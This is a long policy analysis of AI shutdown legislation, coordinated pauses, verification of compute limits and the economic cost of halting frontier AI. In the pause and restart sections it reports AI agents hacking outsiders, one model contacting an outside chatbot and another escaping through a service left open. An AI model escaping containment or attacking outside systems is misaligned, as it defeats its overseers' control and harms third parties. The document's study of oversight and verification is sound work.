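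But a general power can't quickly create an off switch where none exists. Ministers could order a company to shut down a model that hospitals rely on, and then learn that the company had no quick way to move them to an alternative. The best argument for a specific AI law is that it can impose duties in advance, such as requiring companies to maintain an off switch and report incidents. It could also cover events too small for the 2004 act, which ministers did not use even for covid-19.

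Britain also depends on foreign developers much more than the United States does. A British order could cut off British users of an American model, but it couldn't stop the model if it ran on servers in Virginia. To do that, ministers would need the US government to agree or the company to cooperate. A British shutdown power therefore assumes that an ally will help, an assumption the American bill mostly doesn't need.

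### Supporters, critics and the calendar

Several AI safety groups support the bill, including ControlAI, whose US director, Connor Leahy, calls it a great step but wants more done about superintelligence. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies will be able to sell their systems for riskier work if they can reliably stop them. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, though the question presumably didn't mention that a shutdown could disrupt services such as the hospital's scans.

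Critics on the right object to the power itself. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". This is an overstatement, since the Secretary must consult two other officials, find that an incident has occurred, keep the order proportionate and report to Congress. But the complaint has some merit, because AI systems often do things their developers didn't intend, and the definition of loss of control has no minimum level of harm. An administration that wanted to pressure a company could probably find a covered incident in its products. The bill may therefore cover a trivial chatbot fault and still not cover the breach that its sponsors cite.

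Kennedy's bill, the company-controlled version, failed in the Senate on September 16 because of one objection, from Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, according to Touchberry (2026), *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation if it rushed to act before anyone understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026). Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, agrees with him. The argument is stronger against detailed rules than against a requirement that an off switch exist, which is close to what Kennedy's bill proposed.

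At the start of December 2026, the House bill was waiting in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses. Lieu's position has improved. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on November 18, and they will hold the majority from January. If he has to reintroduce the bill, he can rewrite the testing exclusion to account for the Hugging Face breach.

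## What does a pause assume about rivals, verification and restarting?

A pause stops more work for longer than a shutdown order, which applies to one system at one company. It achieves little if competitors carry on, so it depends on rivals stopping too and on someone being able to check that they have. It also depends on some way to tell when it is safe to start again.

### Who stops, and what stops

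"Pause" can mean very different things. One company can stop by itself, several can stop together, or governments can make every developer in their territory stop. Developers might stop training new models but keep selling old ones. If they only hold back releases, they can keep training and use the unreleased models to build better ones. If they stop buying chips, the effect is almost nil this month but large in two years.

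A pause that covers only training could lead to dangerously fast progress when it ends. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3 times a year, and the compute needed to reach a given ability may fall by about two-thirds each year. If both trends continued through a one-year halt in training, developers would restart with about ten times the effective compute they had before. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, calls such unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that AI could advance extremely fast once an agreement collapsed.

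AI Futures Project's own emergency option is for the government to order AI companies to spend all their compute on answering outside customers' requests, leaving none for training or research. The group thinks the United States could impose this today with essentially no preparation, and the companies would keep earning money. But the companies could stockpile data for later training, and their human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply, so the group sees the order as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

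### Offers with conditions

Most serious offers to pause depend on others pausing too. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes an early scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops the relevant work and tells the others, who also stop, and they all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In a survey that the paper cites, 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

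The promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 had no such condition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the promise, the company would have stopped training at a set threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe.

Anthropic offered a replacement in June, saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, traces the offer to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's report *When AI builds itself*. According to The Irish Times (2026), Anthropic said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs to agree, along with rules on what starts and ends it and who oversees it. A company that stopped alone would mostly give up the lead.

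The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" calls for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them. This is less than a pause. Its 1,224 signatories all work at leading AI companies and include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. About 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed it, according to a count in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

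Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was too soft, since phrases like "emerging risks" could mean a model that breaks into another company or one that ends humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is as ambiguous as possible but thinks this was right, because it let people sign who disagree about whether to slow down now. A law would have to be more specific, though. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause.

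In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) set out three steps. Each company gives outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democracies agree on limits, and then governments try to bring in authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed the essay, but it called for a slower pace, which Amodei wrote did not mean halting training.

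At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. On December 6 he moved some way towards a pause, saying the world should aim for a "truly global, verifiable pause" if China took part. Chinese participation would remove only the first of his three reasons. He put the chance of it at "very low", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), and thought it more likely that both sides would slow down without a deal. He expected export controls and the Communist Party's own fear of AI each to play a part in holding China back. Beijing responded by calling for global regulation, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Says Supports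 Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026) reports.

### Why each side waits for the other

This table shows the problem for two developers, or two states, each choosing whether to pause or race. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's result comes first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by pausing.

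People who disagree about a pause often disagree about these numbers. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reason, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, was that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. That puts a very low number on pausing alone in the table. Someone who expects superhuman AI to kill everybody, including its builders, would also put a very low number on racing alone, which removes the temptation to cheat.

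Verification changes the choice by making cheating less profitable. Suppose both sides have agreed to pause and inspectors catch a secret training project with probability p, early enough that the other side can resume and both end up with 2. A cheater can then expect

4 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 4 − 2p

This is less than the 3 from an honest pause only if p is above one half. So inspectors don't need to catch every project, but catching one helps only if they do it before the cheater has built a decisive lead.

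A crisis can raise or lower the chance of catching a cheat that inspectors need. Suppose a loss-of-control incident frightens both governments, so that racing alone is worth 3.2 instead of 4. Inspectors then need only a one-in-six chance. If a war makes racing alone worth 6, they need a three-in-four chance, and war is also when a government is most likely to throw inspectors out. An attack that one state blames on another would probably raise the required chance too, even if an AI model did most of the damage.

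Fear alone isn't enough, however. Suppose the payoff from racing alone falls to 2.5, so both governments would prefer a joint pause. A government that pauses while its rival races still gets only 1. On these numbers, it should pause only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Two frightened governments that cannot talk to each other might therefore both keep racing.

Companies can also respond to each other over time, which makes cheating less attractive because a firm that breaks a pause this month faces renewed competition next month. AI Futures Project thinks this could let companies de-escalate gradually if they all trusted the same risk assessors, but it calls the arrangement very fragile because any leading company could leave and restart the race. The arrangement also fails if one round of competition decides the outcome, which some people expect to happen with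 AI that improves itself.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work this year. The accounts in Kahn, in Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) and in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) give these details:

| Pause | Cause | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
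|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | The Hugging Face breach | Some advanced training | Two weeks | Better security and monitoring |
| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents, one of them during a British government test | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | None published in advance |
| OpenAI, September | A model contacted an outside chatbot | Training and all running of its most capable models | No date set | The gap closed and checked, plus more attacks by testers |
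| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks, to January | The company's satisfaction with its own progress |

Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it to help build later ones, though Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competition, and the 14-day wait may get longer.

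The pauses show that a leading developer can stop training for weeks and still serve customers. They also suggest that developers would know how to use the extra time, contrary to a common objection. Anthropic says its latest delay helped it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Pausing doesn't seem to have hurt the companies much so far. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, a few weeks after its first pause ended. Days later, it disclosed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. Rivals kept working too. The day before Amodei announced the November delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large advance in its Gemini models.

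But these pauses are weak evidence about a long one between states, because a rival can gain little in two weeks. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China in raw capabilities at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers partly learn from American models. On that estimate, a two-week pause would give up very little of the lead, while a one-year pause would give up all of it. Amodei calls even six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

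The companies also chose their own terms. They stopped mostly because their agents had been attacking outsiders, a problem they had good reason to fix whatever their rivals did. Rivals couldn't check that they had stopped, and nobody outside the companies could keep them from restarting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

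### How would anyone check?

Nuclear inspectors have to establish that a state's declarations are both correct and complete, and AI inspectors would too. Declarations are correct if, for example, a data centre the state says is serving customers really is, and complete if the state has no secret data centres. Most of the technical proposals deal with correctness.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, some built into chips, some attached to them, and some relying on people. In the table below, the lead time for embedded evaluators comes from Anthropic's experience, and the lead time for counting chips comes from MIRI's draft treaty. The other lead times are rough guesses.

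| Method | What it can show | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Whether staff know of forbidden work | Weeks |
| Evaluators inside the company | What its models and chips are doing | About two months for a willing company |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Whether the declared chips are there | Four months |
| Devices on network cables | Whether chips exchange enough data to be training | One to two years |
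| Cryptographic proofs | Whether a computation was the declared one | Several years at full scale |
| Checks built into new chips | What each chip has run | Several years, plus time to replace old chips |

Embedded evaluators are the quickest of the more informative methods. Amodei promised them in September, Anthropic agreed terms with the nonprofit METR in October, and in November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That was fast, but Anthropic wanted the evaluators there. The United States and China would first have to agree on the evaluators, and both would worry about spies. AI Futures Project suggests vetting people and settling their access in advance, which would require diplomatic rather than technical work.

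Technical methods require less trust in people. A chip can have a sealed area that signs a record of the programs it has run. This would probably be enough to check a company, which is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres, but a state has the skill and the motive to open the chips. A zero-knowledge proof avoids that weakness by letting an owner prove mathematically that a computation was the declared one, without revealing the model. One system needed 803 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, though the run itself takes a chip about a second or less. Today's leading models are far bigger, so inspectors could check only a small sample of runs this way.

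Checks built into new chips spread slowly even after the design is ready, because old chips stay in use for years. Devices fitted to existing machines would be in place sooner, so AI Futures Project favours preparing a retrofit that lets chips run models but not train them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that verification is probably feasible, even if governments need it very soon, given strong political will and some participation by the monitored countries, but meeting those conditions is most of the difficulty. *How to Catch a GPU* likewise assesses only whether methods are technically feasible, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, which could easily take longer than the engineering.

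Without preparation, countries could still verify a pause by the cruder method of switching the chips off. An idle data centre draws little power and gives off little heat, so another state can check it fairly easily from outside. AI Futures Project expects that an international pause with no groundwork might require each country to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a while. That would also shut down the services that hospitals and companies run on them. The pause would then be much more disruptive than its drafters expected, because nobody had built the tools for a milder one.

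### Inspectors, devices and telephones after a crisis

After a contained loss-of-control incident, verifiers would still have everything they need. Flights, networks and laboratories would be working, and the company responsible would probably welcome outside reviewers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did this summer. But perhaps no other state would care enough to join a pause.

As with chip records, a cyberattack could stop the devices from reporting, and a pathogen could keep the inspectors at home. Even when the devices came back online, each side would wonder whether the attackers had altered them. A draft that relies only on inspectors or only on devices could therefore be left without verification in one of these crises, and AI might cause either one.

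War over Taiwan would be the worst case. Neither side would admit the other's inspectors to data centres it now treated as military sites, and chip factories would stop, ending the supply of new chips with built-in checks. The channel the two governments set up in September 2026 for reporting AI incidents might survive, since enemies often keep some way to communicate. But it could carry only a promise to pause, which the other side would have little reason to believe during a war.

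A crash in AI investment makes the declared list of sites unreliable, though it doesn't affect the inspectors or the networks. Embedded evaluators also lose their positions when the company hosting them closes. But thousands of laid-off engineers could tell inspectors what their former employers had been doing, if their contracts allowed it.

Even a perfectly verified pause in training, like a compute cap, doesn't restrain a dangerous model whose weights are already public. If a rival state has the model instead, other states would want to know whether it is using the model to design a successor. Cable devices can't be used to determine this, because the work may look the same as serving customers. Someone would have to read what the model was being asked to do, and the leading state has the least reason to allow that.

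### Who says the pause is over?

Most drafts are much vaguer about the end of a pause than about the start. The simplest rule is a fixed date, which is unambiguous but may arrive before the danger has passed. The 2023 open letter, for example, asked for a pause of at least six months. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. A fixed date allows this to happen, since a rival could catch up during the pause, or the means for sudden AI progress could build up.

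The alternative is to end the pause when a test is met. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thinks AI systems could seize control within six to twelve months, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. This is a reasonable aim, but honest officials could disagree about whether the world had met it. As a Google DeepMind researcher who signed "Pacing the Frontier" pointed out, people can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

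OpenAI's summer pause is the best evidence so far on restart tests, and it isn't encouraging. In August the company judged that it had improved its security enough to resume, but in September another model got out through a service for looking up website addresses that OpenAI had left open. OpenAI then set a stricter test, which required further attacks by testers as well as proof that the hole was closed. That is better, but it still relies on testers finding the next route before a model does, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has passed.

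AI Futures Project proposes a numerical limit on the risk that each company poses. Several outside groups with employee-level access would estimate that risk, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates and hold every company below the limit, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. If three companies stayed exactly at that limit for a year and their risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%. The group admits that the limit is enormously high by the standards of any other industry, and says that even meeting it might be very hard. It also expects AI companies to put pressure on the assessors. Nobody has a track record of estimating such risks that could justify the weights, so a government could change them to get the answer it wanted.

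The limit would also depend on rivals, since AI Futures Project would relax it if China sped up. That is probably realistic for a pause by one country, but it means the country could restart because it was falling behind, without new evidence that restarting was safe.

When two states pause AI development, it matters who has to agree to a restart. If both must consent, either can hold the other back, and a state building up its own chip industry might refuse until it had caught up. If either may restart alone, the pause lasts only as long as the less patient government wants. A neutral panel could decide, but a government that disliked its answer might ignore it. In each case, the agreement needs a default for when the deciders disagree or can't meet, which is quite likely after a crisis. Continuing the pause by default protects against a hasty restart, but a government that wants to leave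 could use it as an excuse to say that the process has broken down.

A pause can prevent researchers from gathering the evidence that would justify ending it. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time, and that it makes sense now because they can learn so much from today's models. Researchers therefore need to keep running the models while training is stopped. If two states can verify a pause only by switching off most of their chips, alignment researchers lose much of their access to the models, and a year later they may know little more about whether it's safe to resume training.

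A gradual restart avoids some of this. Leicht would combine limits on resources, safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and limits on how far they may advance at a time. Developers could first train a model no more capable than the last one before the pause, let outsiders examine it, and then train a slightly more capable one. Each step would produce evidence for the next decision, and mistakes would be smaller. But a gradual restart would need working inspectors for much longer than a simple pause, because checks would have to continue after training resumed.

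## Could the economy bear a halt after the crisis?

AI companies' voluntary pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, and the companies kept selling their products. A halt that governments imposed after a crisis could last much longer, and it might begin when the economy was already in trouble.

The drafts contain little about who would pay for a halt. Scher and colleagues concede that MIRI's treaty "would impose costs on industry and financial markets" and would mean giving up some useful AI, but they think a serious risk of human extinction justifies this. They expect the halt to last until the safety problems are solved, which could take decades. The treaty limits the economic damage by letting people keep using current models. Miotti's treaty would be more expensive because it bans the use of every system above its ceiling. It obliges states to set up a hotline and share the benefits of safe AI, among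 other things, but none of its obligations covers who bears the losses or how states would finance them. Treaties normally leave these questions open, but a finance minister would need answers within days.

The minister would also need to know how long the halt would last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides its chips between customers, safety research and building stronger systems. The cost to customers is one of three things to work out in the model. The paper compares a ceiling on monthly risk with a deadline, which limits the delay but lets the risk vary. A treasury could estimate the cost of a halt only under the deadline, because the risk ceiling lets the delay grow as long as necessary.

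### How much depends on AI

Barclays estimates that AI investment accounted for up to 25% of US economic growth in 2025, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 in *“互联网泡沫+次贷危机”，AI若暴雷美国经济真伤不起？* (2026). *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) puts the AI build-out at 3.6% of US output, compared with 2.2% for the railways at their peak.

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) puts AI's share of the stock market at about 40%, while the November article by 财联社 puts it at nearly half of the S&P 500. Axios adds that a record third of US wealth rides on "those same equities", but this probably overstates the exposure, because the 财联社 article gives almost the same figure, 35% of household net worth, for shares of every kind. If households' holdings resemble the market as a whole, AI shares make up between 14%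 and 18% of household wealth. This is still a lot, and the 35% held in all shares is well above the 26% reached at the peak of the dot-com bubble.

Debt is harder to measure, because much of what the companies have promised to pay doesn't count as debt. The Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion of such promises at seven big technology companies, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Over $1 trillion is for leases that haven't started yet. The rest is guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for computing power whether or not it uses any. Ordinary public debt linked to advanced computing comes to another $1.1 trillion or more. The European Central Bank counted over $4 trillion of promises at eight companies, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime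 bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Anthropic is one of the eight companies the ECB cited. Fortune reported that its November filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can meet them only if it grows enormously, and a halt would be designed to stop much of that growth.

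These totals make the burden look larger than it is. The payments are due over many years, and the same data centre can be counted twice, once when an AI developer commits to pay a cloud company and again when the cloud company commits to pay the building's owner.

Officials were worried about a sharp market fall before anyone ordered a halt. Lichtenberg reports that when the Federal Reserve surveyed 23 market participants in the autumn, 87% listed AI among the notable threats to financial stability, up from 50% in May. Summarizing the latest stability report from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) put an AI-driven market correction first among three growing dangers in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. In the third week of November, the Nasdaq index fell 10% and its companies lost over $4 trillion in value. This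 was the steepest weekly drop since 2020, according to Croucher (2026) in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. Share futures rebounded the following Monday.

### From one lost customer to a pension fund

If a halt cuts an AI developer's revenue, the developer still owes the cloud company for chips. Contracts usually excuse a party that the law forbids from performing, but rarely excuse a customer who no longer needs what it bought. If the developer can't pay, the cloud company loses that income and still owes rent to the data centre's owner, who has borrowed against that rent. According to the Federal Reserve, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of such loans.

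Chipmakers would lose orders at the same time, and many have also invested in their customers. Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic. The IMF reviewed 14 circular deals of this kind, in which the companies receiving the money had promised $1.4 trillion in future revenue in return for about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt. A halt would therefore reduce a supplier's sales, the value of its investment and its chance of having its loans repaid, all at once. Spreading money across several AI companies gives little protection against such a common-cause failure, because the halt would affect all of them.

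Pension funds own the shares and some of the private loans. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same asset managers, so many might sell together. Households that feel poorer also spend less. In 2025, CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, used conservative published estimates to calculate that $2.25 trillion of gains in AI shares would add $63 billion to consumer spending, or about 2.8 cents for each dollar. If losses cut spending at the same rate, the $4 trillion that Nasdaq companies lost in November would have reduced it by about $110 billion had the loss persisted. Governments would collect less tax on profits, wages and share sales just as claims for unemployment benefits rose.

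How bad this would get depends mostly on whether the losses reach the banks. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) judges that banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their strong links with other lenders. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, the economist Josh Bivens accepts that AI spending could reverse quickly, but he doesn't yet expect a financial crisis and thinks the standard response to a recession would work best.

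In *financial costs of an ai pause* (2026), a private investor estimates how the stock market would react. In the central case, an international agency imposes drastic limits on AI development for two years from 2028, and existing models stay in use. The S&P 500 falls 27.8% at once and is still down 17.6% after a year. The leading AI labs lose 69% of their value and semiconductor companies 56%. Companies outside AI lose 12% but recover nearly all of it within the year. The immediate fall in the market depends little on the length of the pause (27.5% for one year and 29.6% for four), so a government could not reduce it much by promising a short one.

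The model assumes that investors in 2028 would otherwise expect economic growth to climb to 30% a year by 2040, so a large part of the loss it estimates comes from growth that may never happen. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *financial costs of an ai pause* objects that it confuses the stock market with the economy, because money that leaves AI goes to the next-best investment. That is right over several years, but less so in the first few months, when builders have stopped work on the data centres and have not yet found other work. If share values fell by $20 trillion, as the model estimates, CFR's ratio of lost spending to lost share value implies that yearly spending would fall by about $560 billion, a bit under 2% of US output. That could easily cause a recession, but it is far from an economic collapse.

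### Six months for one developer

A halt to training and a halt to use would strain a company very differently. A hypothetical developer sells $5 billion of AI services a month. Under take-or-pay contracts, it spends $2 billion a month on chips that serve customers and $1.5 billion on chips that train new models. Staff and other costs come to $1.3 billion a month, and it has $15 billion in cash. Suppose it loses 5% of its sales when training halts, because some customers had been waiting for a better model.

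| Six months, in $ billion | No halt | Halt to training | Halt to training and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 30.0 | 28.5 | 0 |
| Chips for customers | −12.0 | −12.0 | −12.0 |
| Chips for training | −9.0 | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| Staff and other costs | −7.8 | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Gain or loss | +1.2 | −0.3 | −28.8 |
| Cash at the end | 16.2 | 14.7 | −13.8 |

If the developer can't sell anything, it runs out of money in just over three months. Even if it dismissed every employee, the cost of its chips alone would use up its cash in a little over four months.

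The halt to training costs the developer little at first. If it could rent out its idle training chips for a third of what it pays for them, it would end up $1.5 billion better off than with no halt, though every other developer would be trying to rent out its chips too.

The developer's trouble starts in the seventh month. Developers sign contracts based on the sales they expect, and this one might have agreed to double its chip spending to $7 billion a month because it expected a new model to double its sales. With sales stuck at $4.75 billion, it would lose $3.55 billion a month and run out of cash in about four months. If a $10 billion loan also came due and no lender would refinance it, the cash would last less than six weeks. An official who judged a training halt by its first six months would wrongly conclude that it cost almost nothing.

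### What the crisis does to the bill

After a contained loss-of-control incident, share prices might still be close to their peak, so a halt would destroy the most paper wealth when the public had seen little harm. But the government would be well placed to respond, because its tax receipts and ability to borrow would be intact.

A halt does less economic damage after a crash in AI investment, because the crash has already done much of it. Parekh reports that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. If lending had stopped altogether, a ban on new training clusters would not reduce investment further. Croucher argues that slower spending might even help the industry, and points to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when many network builders went bankrupt but demand eventually caught up with the networks.

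However, the government might be rescuing the same companies it wanted to halt. It could make a pause a condition of the rescue, which would be simpler than passing a law because the company would have to accept the pause to get the money. But once a government has lent a developer $50 billion, taxpayers could lose most of it if a halt on using the developer's models bankrupts the company. Treasury officials would then have a strong reason to want the models back on sale.

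A cyberattack would make it much more costly to halt the use of AI, but less costly to halt training. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes how banks use machine learning to detect fraud and how large companies have built leading AI models into their security work. A country that loses access to such models loses both protection and productivity. By the IMF's count, in more than 70% of cases reported this year, attackers exploited a software flaw that its maker had had almost no time to fix. Demand for AI that finds and repairs flaws would therefore rise during an attack. Defenders would also pay to use the chips left idle by a halt to training, which would offset some of its cost.

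War over Taiwan would stop most new chip production, so companies would have to cancel much of their planned building anyway. Existing chips would become more valuable, which would help lenders who had accepted them as collateral. But the armed forces would want to use the best models, and the wider recession would leave governments with less money to compensate anyone. France and Britain might have little to spend even without a war. The Economist, in an article reprinted by The Nightly as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*, finds it hard to imagine that markets would allow either country much stimulus after an American crash.

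If the dangerous model belongs to a rival state, a domestic halt costs the economy just as much but leaves that model running. Halting the use of domestic models would be especially damaging because foreign customers could switch to the rival's developers, and some wouldn't return.

### Could the companies demand compensation?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. An order to stop using property usually doesn't count as a taking. In 1942 the government closed most American gold mines to free miners and equipment for metals the war effort needed. The mine owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled against them because the government had not taken over the mines. The closure order looks quite similar to an order to stop training AI models. In 2002 the court also held that a 32-month ban on building around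 Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. It said judges should weigh how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action.

A government that seized chips or weights for its own use would be in a weaker position. The 2024 model law from the Center for AI Policy would let the president seize weights, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have officials study nationalisation. Compensation is normally based on market value at the time of seizure, so a seizure after a crash would cost less than one during the boom. If a developer's model had caused the disaster, victims' claims might reduce the company's value further.

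Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how a hurried halt can lead to legal claims from companies. Within days of the Fukushima accident in 2011, German authorities ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. The energy company RWE challenged the order for its Biblis plant, and the courts found it unlawful, in part because officials had not first given the company a hearing. Meanwhile, parliament passed a law setting a closing date for every reactor. In 2016 the constitutional court upheld most of that law but required compensation for some of the companies' losses, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. One of them, the Swedish company Vattenfall, had also brought a claim before international arbitrators. Foreign investors in an AI developer might be able to do the same under an investment treaty.

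The German companies got their money ten years after the accident, and their lawsuits didn't get the oldest reactors restarted. Similar claims would probably raise the eventual cost of an AI halt without preventing it, unless a judge suspended the order at the start. A developer with three months of cash couldn't wait ten years for a settlement, so compensation law would do little to keep it in business.

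### Did the lockdowns prove that a halt is possible?

Many people think economic dependence rules out a long halt. Axios lists the economic stakes among the enormous obstacles to a slowdown. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, written by an investor, predicts that the losses would create only "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken a pause, and that voters who fear for their jobs would push for a strong one.

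The spring of 2020 showed that an economy can survive a sudden halt to much of its activity. Governments closed shops, schools and borders, and the United States lost about 22 million jobs in two months. Congress passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion within weeks. Keeping five developers like the invented one in business through a six-month halt to AI use would take $69 billion, about 3% of that. The fall in share prices, the idle builders and the disruption to customers would cost far more than the developers' bills, but a government that paid those bills would stop many of the defaults from spreading.

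Governments could borrow more cheaply in 2020 than they can now. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was below 1% for most of that year, and by November 2026 it was near 5%. Borrowing $2.2 trillion costs about $22 billion a year in interest at 1% and $110 billion at 5%. The Federal Reserve was also cutting interest rates in 2020, whereas it is now raising them. Vamvakidis and Wu conclude that policymakers have much less room to support the economy after a shock than in the past.

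Investors also expected the lockdowns to end. American shares fell by about a third in five weeks but had recovered fully by August, because most closed businesses would be able to do much the same work when they reopened. A halt that lasts until AI is safe has no expected end date. People could also see the reason for the lockdowns, since hospitals were filling up. After an AI incident that harmed few people, many voters would see their pensions fall without seeing the danger the halt was meant to prevent.

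An AI halt would be easier to bear than the lockdowns in one way. The lockdowns took away the wages of waiters and shop workers, who had few savings, while the immediate losses from an AI halt would fall heavily on shareholders. The richest 1% of American households own more than half of the shares and mutual funds that individuals hold, according to Federal Reserve data that 财联社 cites. These households can bear losses more easily than the workers could, but they also have better access to politicians.

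The lockdowns also show why comparing a halt with normal times is misleading. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone data to compare nearby American areas under different rules in 2020. Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only seven of them. Most people stayed home because they were afraid. After a destructive AI attack, some customers would likewise stop using AI, insurers would refuse to cover it and lenders would delay loans. The halt would cost only what it added to those losses, which could be much less than the $20 trillion in the investor's model.

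Policymakers would have to weigh that cost against the chance of a second disaster. Suppose a halt costs an extra $1 trillion and another disaster would cost $10 trillion. The halt is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than ten percentage points. Scher and colleagues count human extinction among the possible outcomes, so on their view a far smaller reduction would justify a halt. Someone who thinks the first disaster was a fluke might doubt that a halt would lower the chance by even one percentage point, and economic forecasts can't settle that disagreement.

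The political pressure would probably be worst in the first year or two. After that, investors would have taken their losses, builders would have found other work, and businesses would have adapted to the models they had. The halt would still be holding back growth and new medicines, but people rarely protest about benefits that never arrive.

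## Would the states a proposal counts on still cooperate?

A government that can sustain a halt at home still needs other governments to help carry out many of the proposed measures. Some would have to stop their companies from selling chips or chip-making machines. Others would have to accept limits on their own developers, or let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

| Draft | Governments it needs | What they have to do |
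|---|---|---|
| American chip cut-off | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan | Stop sales of chips, memory, machines and materials |
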